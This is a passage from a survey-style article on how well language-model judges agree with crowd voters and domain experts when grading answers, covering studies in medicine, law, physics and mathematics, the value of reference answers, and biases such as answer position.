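The judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 matched the human votes on MT-Bench no more often than GPT-4 had in 2023, even though language models had improved greatly in between. This is probably because the voters disagree with each other, which limits how often any judge can match them.

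Agreement is much lower on votes about recent models. Lushtaku and colleagues had seven newer judges regrade comparisons between 20 popular models from the Arena, and the judges' kappas with the human votes were only 0.11 to 0.17. The researchers then regraded 200 items themselves, in English and French, and reached 0.2. This is higher than any of the judges' kappas, although the researchers write that the judges outperformed them. Because people agree so little with each other, the low kappas are weak evidence that the judges are bad.

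Model judges can agree with people very closely when the criterion is clear. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses. Overall preferences are harder to predict, and the choice of judge matters more. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts on AI-written research plans 75% of the time, while Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 50% of the time.

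*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, reports a kappa of 0.54 between its GPT-5.6 judge and experts, and an average kappa of 0.43 between two experts. The paper calls 0.43 a ceiling for the judge, but the judge exceeded it, perhaps for the same reason as in the A, A, B example.

A judge may sometimes disagree with people because it has checked the answer more carefully. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let users submit their own data and choose between two complete analyses, with no option to call a tie. Three recent judges agreed with the users on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Users were more likely than the judges to pick the report with more charts, while the judges' explanations emphasized validation and statistical support more.

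In 37 of these comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Each judge chose the more correct report in 25 to 29 of them, but users chose it in only 15. The judges had decided which report was more correct, so this doesn't prove that the users were wrong.

Judges also disagree with one another about what matters most. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. Two judges picked the same overall winner 74% of the time. When they picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the separate qualities, excluding two judges with severe position bias. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which home-workout answer was better, although all of them thought the same answer was more specific. Different priorities don't explain all of the disagreement,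 because judges who picked different winners agreed about factual accuracy only 64% of the time.

Cao and colleagues raised the judges' agreement with existing labels from 66% to 72% just by changing how much weight each quality received. Some of those labels came from people, and others from AI models or benchmark rules. The right weights depended on the dataset, since longer answers tended to win in one and lose in another, so there is no single human preference for a judge to match.

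Rankings of recent models are also less certain than the high correlations from 2024 suggest. The three judges in DSArena each ranked 12 models, and their rankings had correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the users' ranking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that uncorrected verdicts could put Chatbot Arena's models in a different order from the human votes. Lushtaku and colleagues used a judge to estimate Elo ratings for their 20 models, and the estimates differed from the human ratings by 54 points on average. A lead of 54 points corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons, so errors of that size can easily change the order of neighboring models on a leaderboard.

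## Do judges agree with subject experts?

Most of the human votes in the previous section came from graduate students and visitors to a website, who might not notice bad medical advice in a well-written answer. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge with dietitians and psychologists. The study tested the judge, not the models that wrote the answers, although researchers sometimes cite it alongside capability benchmarks.

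### Dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski and colleagues used 25 instructions from dietetics and 25 from psychology. GPT-4o and the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo answered each one, and ten dietitians and ten psychologists picked the better answers in their own field. GPT-4 compared the same answers using the researchers' adapted version of AlpacaEval. The comparisons covered overall preference and narrower questions, such as which answer was clearer.

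| Graders | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

People often quote the second row because its figures appear in the abstract. Guessing would match the experts about half the time, so with its ordinary prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the experts at a rate only about halfway between guessing and the experts' agreement with one another.

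The experts' explanations suggest that they disagreed with the judge because they noticed harmful or outdated advice it had missed, and because they valued brevity while it rewarded detail. A detailed calorie plan, for example, might look helpful to most readers but be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

A judge may also emphasize different criteria than an expert would. *Evaluation Workflows for Large Language Models (LLMs) that Integrate Domain Expertise* (Szymanski, 2025) summarizes a related study in which experts, lay users and language models each wrote criteria for grading answers. The experts wrote criteria about facts and long-term effects, the lay users focused more on clarity and ease of use, and the models mostly covered the immediate requirements of the task.

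### How strong is this evidence?

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers combined the votes of ten experts. Each of the judge's percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 25, so the researchers probably reduced the votes to one verdict per instruction. If so, 64% means 16 of 25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 80%. Combining the two fields gives 31 of 50, or 62%, with an interval of 48% to 74%. This interval is too wide to rule out that the judge is guessing, or that it agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other.

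The comparison with human agreement may also be unfair, but in the judge's favor. If the expert verdict was a majority vote, the judge's agreement rate should be compared with how often one expert matches the majority. When two experts agree 75% of the time, one expert matches the majority of a large group roughly 75% to 85% of the time, depending on how the disagreements are spread across the questions. The judge would then be further behind than the table suggests.

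So the study gives good reasons to worry about judges in expert fields, but its percentages are too imprecise to estimate how often judges are wrong. It also tested only one judge, which is now several generations old.

### Telling the judge to act as an expert

The expert prompt applies the idea behind ExpertPrompting to the judge instead of the candidate model. It raised overall agreement by 4 percentage points in each field, but each field had only 25 instructions, so this is a difference of one verdict.

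In mental health, the same prompt lowered agreement about clarity much more, from 70% to 40%, but this drop could easily be chance. The figures would fit a fall from 7 of 10 to 4 of 10, a change of only three verdicts. They can't be out of 25, because 70% of 25 isn't a whole number.

*LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as a sign that expert personas may make judges worse. That reading fits the clarity result but not the overall preferences. The study is too small to show whether the persona helps, and there is no strong reason to expect it to, since telling GPT-4 that it is a dietitian gives it no information about which advice is out of date.

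### Which people does the judge agree with?

Szymanski and colleagues also asked lay users to compare the answers, and the judge agreed with them 80% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4 judged the answers more like a lay user than an expert. The researchers report a p-value below 0.0001 for the lay-user result, which can't come from 25 items per group. With so few items, a difference between 80% and 64% would give a p-value of about 0.2. The researchers may have counted individual votes, which aren't independent if the same people vote many times.

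A judge can also agree more with experts than with lay people. SummEval, the set of graded summaries, has separate ratings from experts and from crowdworkers, people who are paid to do small online tasks. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings but only 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap, and a panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

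The crowdworkers' ratings depended mainly on which article was summarized, while the experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports that the crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion. The crowdworkers may not have read very carefully, which would make their ratings a poor standard for any judge. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless it specifies who gave the ratings.

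### How often do the experts agree?

Experts disagree much more on some tasks than on others, so the same agreement figure can be good or bad. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of research reports that AI systems had produced. The GPT-5.5 judge matched 68% of the individual experts' verdicts, the same figure as the expert-prompted judge in dietetics. But here two experts agreed only 58% of the time, so the judge did better than a second expert would have. (The test had only ten pairs of reports, and the confidence interval for the judge ran from 54% to 80%.)

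Two larger studies also found that judges came close to the experts. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts and judges checked whether answers to 101 tasks met each rubric item. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several judges scored 72 research ideas on six qualities without knowing which system produced each one.

| Study | Measure | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
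|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | Agreement | 64% | 75% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Agreement | 68% | 58% |
| *PRBench*, o4-mini | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The choice of judge still matters. Claude Haiku 4.5's kappa in *PRBench* was 0.54, and the weakest judge in *InsightPro*, Qwen3.8-27B, had a correlation of only 0.43 with the experts. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, a study of oil and gas drilling reports, found that smaller judges lost track of numbers and technical terms even with a structured prompt. Larger judges were more consistent, but changing the prompt or the way of combining scores could make them much less reliable.

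### Medicine and mental health

Agreement in medicine depends heavily on what the judge assesses. Diekmann and colleagues used 1,080 answers from four small models to questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website. Three people with medical or public health training graded each answer on eight measures, and five open-weight models graded the same answers without seeing a reference answer. The table shows six of the measures.

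| Measure | Average agreement with the human grade | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 98% | 95–99% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95% | 93–97% |
| Likelihood of harm | 79% | 57–93% |
| Extent of possible harm | 70% | 41–91% |
| Missing content | 68% | 13–89% |
| Empathy | 49% | 30–61% |

The highest accuracy figures are less impressive because, on some measures, most answers deserved the same grade, so a judge could score well by giving that grade every time. Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, two quite different judges, had identical accuracy on all eight measures. This could be an error in the table, or both judges may have given nearly every answer the most common grade.

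To check for this, the researchers had ChatGPT write 35 plausible answers that contradicted medical consensus. The judges missed only one, which claimed that people can catch Kyasanur Forest disease, a viral infection, from unpasteurized milk. Milk does spread some other diseases, such as brucellosis, so this is an easy mistake. The result is decent evidence that the judges could recognize false medical claims, but the researchers didn't use these answers to test whether the judges could assess harm or empathy.

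*CQA-Eval* (2025) found a similar division with GPT-4o, a stronger judge, on longer answers to clinical questions. On correctness and relevance, GPT-4o could agree with experts at least as much as they agreed with one another, but the paper doesn't claim this for judging whether an answer explained the risks. More detailed grading instructions helped only sometimes. The paper recommends using a judge to supplement experts when their time is scarce, not to replace them.

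The results for mental health are mixed. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four judges with human ratings of 1,000 conversations. The judges' scores broadly followed the human ratings but were too high. Inflated scores may not change a ranking much, but they matter if a developer uses them to decide whether a chatbot is safe enough to release.

Judges seem to agree more with experts when the criteria are specific. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. It cites an earlier mental health study in which judges agreed very little with people, and suggests that the 10-point scale and broad criteria may have been the cause. With criteria that clinicians had helped to design, the best single judge reached a kappa of 0.75, according to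 *aipsy-judge* (2026). A "jury" that combined several judges' verdicts did no better, at 0.74.

Experts can also differ in strictness. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), two experts rated chatbots' responses to people in a mental health crisis. One gave the higher rating in 33.2% of cases and the other in 6.8%. The judge's ratings fell within the normal variation between the two experts. However, a judge that matched either expert exactly would have looked biased when compared with the other.

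### German law exams

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a judge grades answers by people and answers by models, which most of these studies don't do. It used German law exam cases, which require a written solution that states the relevant rule, defines its terms, applies it to the facts and reaches a conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini graded the solutions out of 100, using a reference solution and a rubric with ten parts.

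The researchers checked the judge on 45 solutions, three for each of 15 cases. For each case, they chose one by a person working without AI, one by a person who could use AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing where it came from. The table compares the judge's grades with the reviewers' average grades, counting both kinds of human solution as human-written.

| | Human-written (30) | Model-written (15) |
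|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score minus reviewers' | −0.01 points | −0.47 points |
| Typical distance from reviewers' average | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reviewers the judge could replace | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The judge's average score was almost exactly right for both groups, but only because scores that were too high and too low cancelled out. The last row comes from the alternative annotator test, which requires a judge to win against at least half of the reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini passed on the human-written solutions but failed on the model-written ones, which are the kind a judge has to grade in a capability evaluation.

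The reviewers agreed with each other about as much on model-written solutions as on solutions by people working without AI, so disagreement among reviewers doesn't explain the failure. They agreed less on solutions by people who could use AI.

All six judges that Nagl and colleagues tested failed the test on the model-written solutions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of them, far fewer than the test requires. On 6 of the 9 solutions used to compare GPT-5.4-mini with one reviewer, the model's grades were closer to the other reviewers' grades, but this was not enough to count as a win over that reviewer.

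In the raw comparisons, GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close to the other reviewers as the person it replaced 61% of the time on human-written solutions, but only 40% of the time on model-written ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure rose from 54% to 64%. Opus failed the test on model-written solutions mainly because there were too few of them, so the results don't show that judges in general are worse at grading model-written answers.

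Relative to the reviewers, five of the six judges were more generous to model-written solutions than to human-written ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored the human-written solutions about 7 points higher than the reviewers did and the model-written ones 18 points higher. A benchmark that used such a judge to compare models with people would make the models look too good.

The ranking of models was more stable. All five alternative judges ranked the twelve models in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, though the judges could all share a bias.

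### What the legal studies have in common

*SoK* (Nagl, October 2026), a review of legal grading, argues that a task-specific rubric is the best way to improve a judge's agreement with people. The clearest example is a study of German law exams that used GPT-5 as the judge. The study measured agreement using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Without a sample solution or a grading scheme, kappa was 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law. With both, it rose to 0.60 and 0.91, and the public-law figure equalled the agreement between human graders.

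However, the improvement may not generalize, because the public-law result comes from only 16 exam scripts and the same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the human graders.

An LM judge can miss fundamental errors even when it has a good rubric. In a Polish study, a judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam that qualifies people to decide public-procurement appeals. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, scoring them 8 to 37. Three judgments are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a scoring error this large matters a lot if the score decides whether someone can practise.

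An LM judge can also favor the usual view too strongly. In a study of Thai bar exams, the grading rules did not settle one issue, and three examiners split over it. Of 26 LM judges, 22 gave scores at or near the majority's, and none reproduced the minority view, although it was defensible. If judges were evaluated by agreement with the majority, this would count as a success. Under German exam law, by contrast, examiners may not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong.

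Nagl points out that studies rarely compare LM judges and people in the same way. In one test of legal research, LM judges agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while individual attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64. A majority verdict is easier to match than a single attorney's, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the LM judges were better than an attorney.

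The review concludes that judges with expert rubrics are suitable for practice feedback and for benchmarks that compare models, but should do no more than assist the examiner when a student's grade is at stake. That seems right, since errors can't average out over a student's single grade as they do over a benchmark.

### Soboroff's objection

Ian Soboroff, who works on search evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that some evaluations shouldn't use models as judges even if the models agree well with people. To test a search engine, evaluators need judgments of whether each document is relevant to a query. Soboroff points out that deciding which documents are relevant is also the search engine's job. If a model were the best available judge of relevance, developers could use it as the search engine.

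When a judge model's labels are used as the answer key, the evaluation can't show that a system is more accurate than the judge. Suppose a judge labels 90% of documents correctly. A search system that labelled every document correctly would match only 90% of the judge's labels, while a copy of the judge would match 100%, so the better system would get the lower score. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a new model loses points when it corrects an old judge's mistakes.

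Soboroff acknowledges that human labels impose a ceiling too. But a search engine is supposed to find what people would consider relevant, so it makes sense to measure it against human judgement rather than an older model's. The judges in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, the search study described earlier, favored systems built on language models, which is consistent with this argument.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already considered this problem and suggested two replies. One is that the judge may be too expensive to run on every document for every search, while an evaluator can afford to run it on a few thousand documents. The judge still sets a ceiling, but it may be well above the systems under test. This reply is less convincing for chatbots, because the candidate model is often as large and expensive as the judge.

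The other reply is that the judge may have information the candidate lacks, an exception Soboroff accepts. If people have already labelled some documents for the test's queries, a model that learns from those labels can fairly evaluate systems that haven't seen them. An expert's reference answer or rubric gives a judge the same kind of advantage, which is probably one reason the legal judges did better with a grading scheme.

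*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends a similar division of labor. People list the separate pieces of information a good answer should contain (search researchers call these "nuggets"), and the model only checks whether each one is there. This is a safeguard only if people, not another model, write the nuggets. How accurate the grading can be then depends mostly on the experts' list, so a correct answer that takes an approach they didn't anticipate can still lose points.

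## Can a judge mark an answer when it does not know the right one?

Evaluators without an expert's reference answer or rubric often rely on the argument that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is clearly true for some problems. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 and 97 work takes only one multiplication.

The argument works only if the judge can check the answer without answering the question itself. It might multiply the factors, run a program on test cases, or follow a proof one step at a time. But nothing in the reply "Jack Nicholson" helps a judge work out who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975. Unless it has a reference answer or can search the web, the judge has to remember the winner, just as the candidate did.

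The judge also has to carry out the check. Easy multiplication doesn't help if the judge skips it and accepts 89 and 97 because the reply sounds confident.

### Wrong answers that mislead the judge

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to make checks it could make. Their test on ten math questions, mentioned earlier, had a third condition, in which the judging prompt included a solution GPT-4 had written separately.

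| What GPT-4 did | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|
| Graded with the standard prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solved the problem in its reply, then graded | 6 of 20 |
| Graded with its own solution, written separately, as a reference | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 wrote the separate solution itself, so the solution added no outside knowledge. The difference was that GPT-4 wrote it before seeing the candidates' answers. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 could solve an elementary problem when asked separately, but misgraded the candidates' answers to it. Even when told to solve the problem first, GPT-4 often made exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading. A language model's output depends on everything in its prompt, so a plausible wrong solution there can influence how the model solves the problem.

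The twenty cases come from only ten questions, so the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be due to chance, although the drop from 14 to 3 probably isn't. The remedy also depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. If the judge's own solution is wrong, it may reject correct answers because they differ from that solution.

### JudgeBench

Human preferences are a poor test of whether a judge recognizes correct answers to hard questions, because people may not recognize them either. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead built *JudgeBench* from questions with known answers, taken from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Since the same model wrote both, a judge can't rely on differences in style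 between models.

Automatic checkers sometimes reject a right answer because of its format, so Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check the answers too and dropped any on which the two methods disagreed. This left 350 pairs of answers. A judge compares each pair in both orders and gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first. Random verdicts would score only 25%, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing these results as only slightly better than guessing. A judge with no knowledge could reach 50% only by choosing an answer arbitrarily and sticking to it when the answers swapped places. GPT-4o may therefore have had some ability to tell the answers apart, but it still failed on almost half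 of the pairs.

Reasoning models did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% in early 2025, and GPT-5 and the best fine-tuned judge have since scored higher, as described earlier. Newer judges can therefore detect many of the mistakes GPT-4o made in 2024, but these scores don't measure how well they detect the mistakes of current models, which are probably harder to notice.

A judge may be especially bad at detecting mistakes in its own answers. Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs but 44.8% on the Claude pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy was also lower on the Claude pairs, but by less than 3 points, so greater difficulty alone does not explain Claude's drop. The method selects questions that the answering model gets right only some of the time, and the model is also an unreliable judge on those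 questions.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the JudgeBench questions. The table compares the percentage of questions each model solved correctly with the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Math: solving | Math: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
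| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

(The paper gives Llama's solving scores for math and reasoning in the wrong columns. The percentages match whole numbers of questions only if they change places.)

The overall scores for solving and judging are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But the scores are hard to compare directly, because a judge has to choose correctly between two answers twice, while a solver has to find the answer once. GPT-4o's solving score was also likely to be near half, because the test used questions it answered inconsistently.

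All four models were better at judging math than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. A mathematical argument shows its steps, so a judge can look for the one that fails. A judge that only reads a program has to work out how the program would behave on tests the judge can't see. If the judge could run those tests, checking the program would probably be much easier than writing it.

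*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares a large model's accuracy as a judge on two sets of questions, those on which it could improve a flawed answer by itself and those on which it needed a user's feedback. The model judged pairs of answers written by a smaller model, and its accuracy was 15.5 percentage points lower on the questions where it had needed feedback.

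### Who wrote the reference answer?

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reference answer can make up for what the judge doesn't know. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions. Writing and checking each one took about an hour. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or not sure. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

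Five of the six models then served as judges. Experts had graded these models' own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had not. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
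|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An answer written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o judged better when it saw its own answer and that answer was right, but seemed to judge worse when the answer was wrong. None of the five judges compared pairs of answers better with its own wrong answer as the reference than with no reference. This is the weakness in Zheng and colleagues' remedy, and an evaluator without an answer key can't tell which questions it affects.

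A human-written reference helped even more when GPT-4o graded one answer at a time, as judges usually do in capability evaluations. On the questions it had answered incorrectly, its kappa rose from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81 with one.

The human references helped mainly because they were correct. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues also gave all five judges its answers as references. The average kappa was 0.61 with these answers, 0.69 with the human ones and 0.46 with none. People can therefore save time by checking model-written references instead of writing their own, but skipping the check is risky. GPT-4 wrote the references that came with MT-Bench, and 15 of the 40 for math and reasoning had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

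Matching an answer to a correct reference is much easier than grading without one. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), an open-weight model that saw the reference agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human verdicts. This is good evidence that the judge can match answers, but if the human graders used the same references, it doesn't tell us whether those references were right.

### Proofs and other long answers

A short reference answer isn't enough to grade a proof, because a model can reach the right conclusion by invalid reasoning. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Mathematical experts, who had the official solutions, spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough support or depended on an earlier mistake.

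Twenty-nine models then graded the same solutions. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right items a judge accepts and the share of wrong items it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

| Judge | Whole solutions | Individual steps | Finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 83.4% | 52.5% |
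| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2% | 70.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 56.2% | 52.4% |

GPT-5 was a good judge of whether a proof was valid, but less good at finding the first error. Weaker judges passed nearly every step. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the right steps but rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. Both percentages can be calculated from their ordinary and harmonic means, which the paper reports. A judge that can't follow the material may therefore err mostly in one direction, giving a candidate model far too high a score.

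Some judges detect a mistake but don't penalize it enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared models' grades for students' math solutions with experts' grades. In the cases the paper examines, the judge was too generous when a solution looked plausible or ended with the right answer. In two of these cases, it identified the student's main error but still gave too many points. Giving the judge the right answer would not have fixed this, because it had already identified the error.

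The researchers also tested judges on 224 solutions written by a model. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 1.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.2 for Qwen 3.5 Plus, 1.6 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers consider a difference of 2 points or more large enough to matter in practice, so the choice of judge was still important in 2026.

A rubric can list what the judge should look for, but the judge may still be too lenient. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, adding a detailed rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62. The judge still consistently scored the models' work higher than the experts did.

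### When the reference answer is wrong

A reference answer helps only if it is right, and the people who write them for very hard questions sometimes make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a leading expert in its specialty about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search and other tools, solved 49.

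Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

A language-model judge was not to blame, because there wasn't one. Chandra and colleagues had avoided using a judge so as not to add another source of error. Where the answer was a formula, they gave the agents values for the quantities in it and asked for a number. These numbers are very hard to guess, so when an expert corrects a calculation and gets the model's number, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. (Some experts had used AI tools on their own problems, so an expert and a model could still share a mistake.)

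Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for this problem in six existing benchmarks. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors and found that the model was wrong in only 19. In 194 cases the question or the reference was faulty, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One question, for example, asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

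The type of grader made a large difference. Two of the benchmarks graded answers with fixed rules, which accounted for 88 of the 95 grader errors. Under one set of rules, $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ earned no credit because the reference was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, although the two are equal. Two others used language-model judges for at least part of the grading. Of the 120 apparent errors on those, 104 came from faulty questions or references and only 7 from the grader. The judges were mostly applying the answer key correctly, but the key was often wrong. (Ansari and colleagues could not count grader errors on the remaining two benchmarks.)

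Correcting these faults raised GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, from 47.3% to 78.7%. However, the reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed on every attempt, and they removed 86 of the 202 physics questions. Removing that many failed questions would alone raise the score to about 82%. The review also couldn't find wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

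CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is better evidence because the physicists reviewed every question, whether or not the model had failed it. They repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed only one. With the same judge before and after, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 6% of a benchmark's key is wrong and a right answer to any of those questions loses the point. If a model misses 40% of the other questions, about one in seven of its apparent errors comes from the key. If it misses only 2%, about three in four come from the key. The benchmark then can't distinguish an excellent model from a perfect one, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the experts could score higher than either. This is the ceiling Soboroff described, except that the limit here comes from human experts instead of a judge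 model.

To find such errors, evaluators can ask experts to review the questions that the strongest models miss. A model repeatedly giving the same answer is not enough to show that the key is wrong. Ansari and colleagues found questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol made the same mistake in all four attempts. In one, it correctly calculated the three numbers it needed but added their reciprocals each time instead of the numbers. If experts review only the misses, corrections will almost always raise scores, so they should also review a sample of answers that match the key.

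### Can a weaker judge grade a stronger model?

A weaker judge can grade a stronger model if the judge has a correct reference and the model's answers are easy to compare with that reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade better with human-written references than GPT-4o could without them.

The results for olympiad proofs suggest that a weaker judge can sometimes grade answers without a reference too. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 completely correct solutions out of 72, but its balanced accuracy when judging whole solutions was 78%. This is good evidence that checking a proof can be easier than writing one. But Claude was much worse at finding the first wrong step, so it probably rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reason.

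Training can also help a small model judge a larger one. On JudgeBench, a reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the right answer in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o, which had written the answers. The comparison somewhat favors the reward model, because it scores each answer separately and so can't lose credit for changing its verdict when the answers are swapped.

A computer proof checker is an extreme example of a weaker judge. It may be unable to find a proof, but it can confirm that every step follows if someone has written the proof in a formal language. OpenAI published a formal proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask.

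Most open-ended answers don't come with anything so easy to check. If a stronger model gives medical advice that contradicts what the judge learned in training, the judge can't tell from the text alone whether the advice is wrong or based on newer information. Experts can grade a sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong, but this can save only a limited amount of human grading when the judge is no more accurate than the candidate model. An evaluator can also give the judge the same test as the candidates. If the judge can't answer the questions, its verdicts need a reference answer or some other check.

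## What sways a judge besides the quality of the answer?

A judge that can recognize a good answer may still change its verdict because of something irrelevant, such as which answer comes first. Researchers measure this kind of bias by changing one feature that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdict changes. Position is easy to test by swapping the two answers, but length and authorship are harder because longer answers and answers by stronger models are often better.

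### Position

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. They showed three judges each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

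In the few remaining cases, the judge broke the required format. Claude-v1 was partly influenced by the assistants' names and apparently favored the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, it favored the first answer in only 11% of cases and the second in 29%.

The test is deliberately hard, and even people couldn't tell some of the answers apart. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma et al., 2024) used more varied answers, from about 40 models, and collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges. On MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same winner in both orders 82% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku 57%. On a set of software development tasks, Claude 3 Haiku did so 23% of the time.

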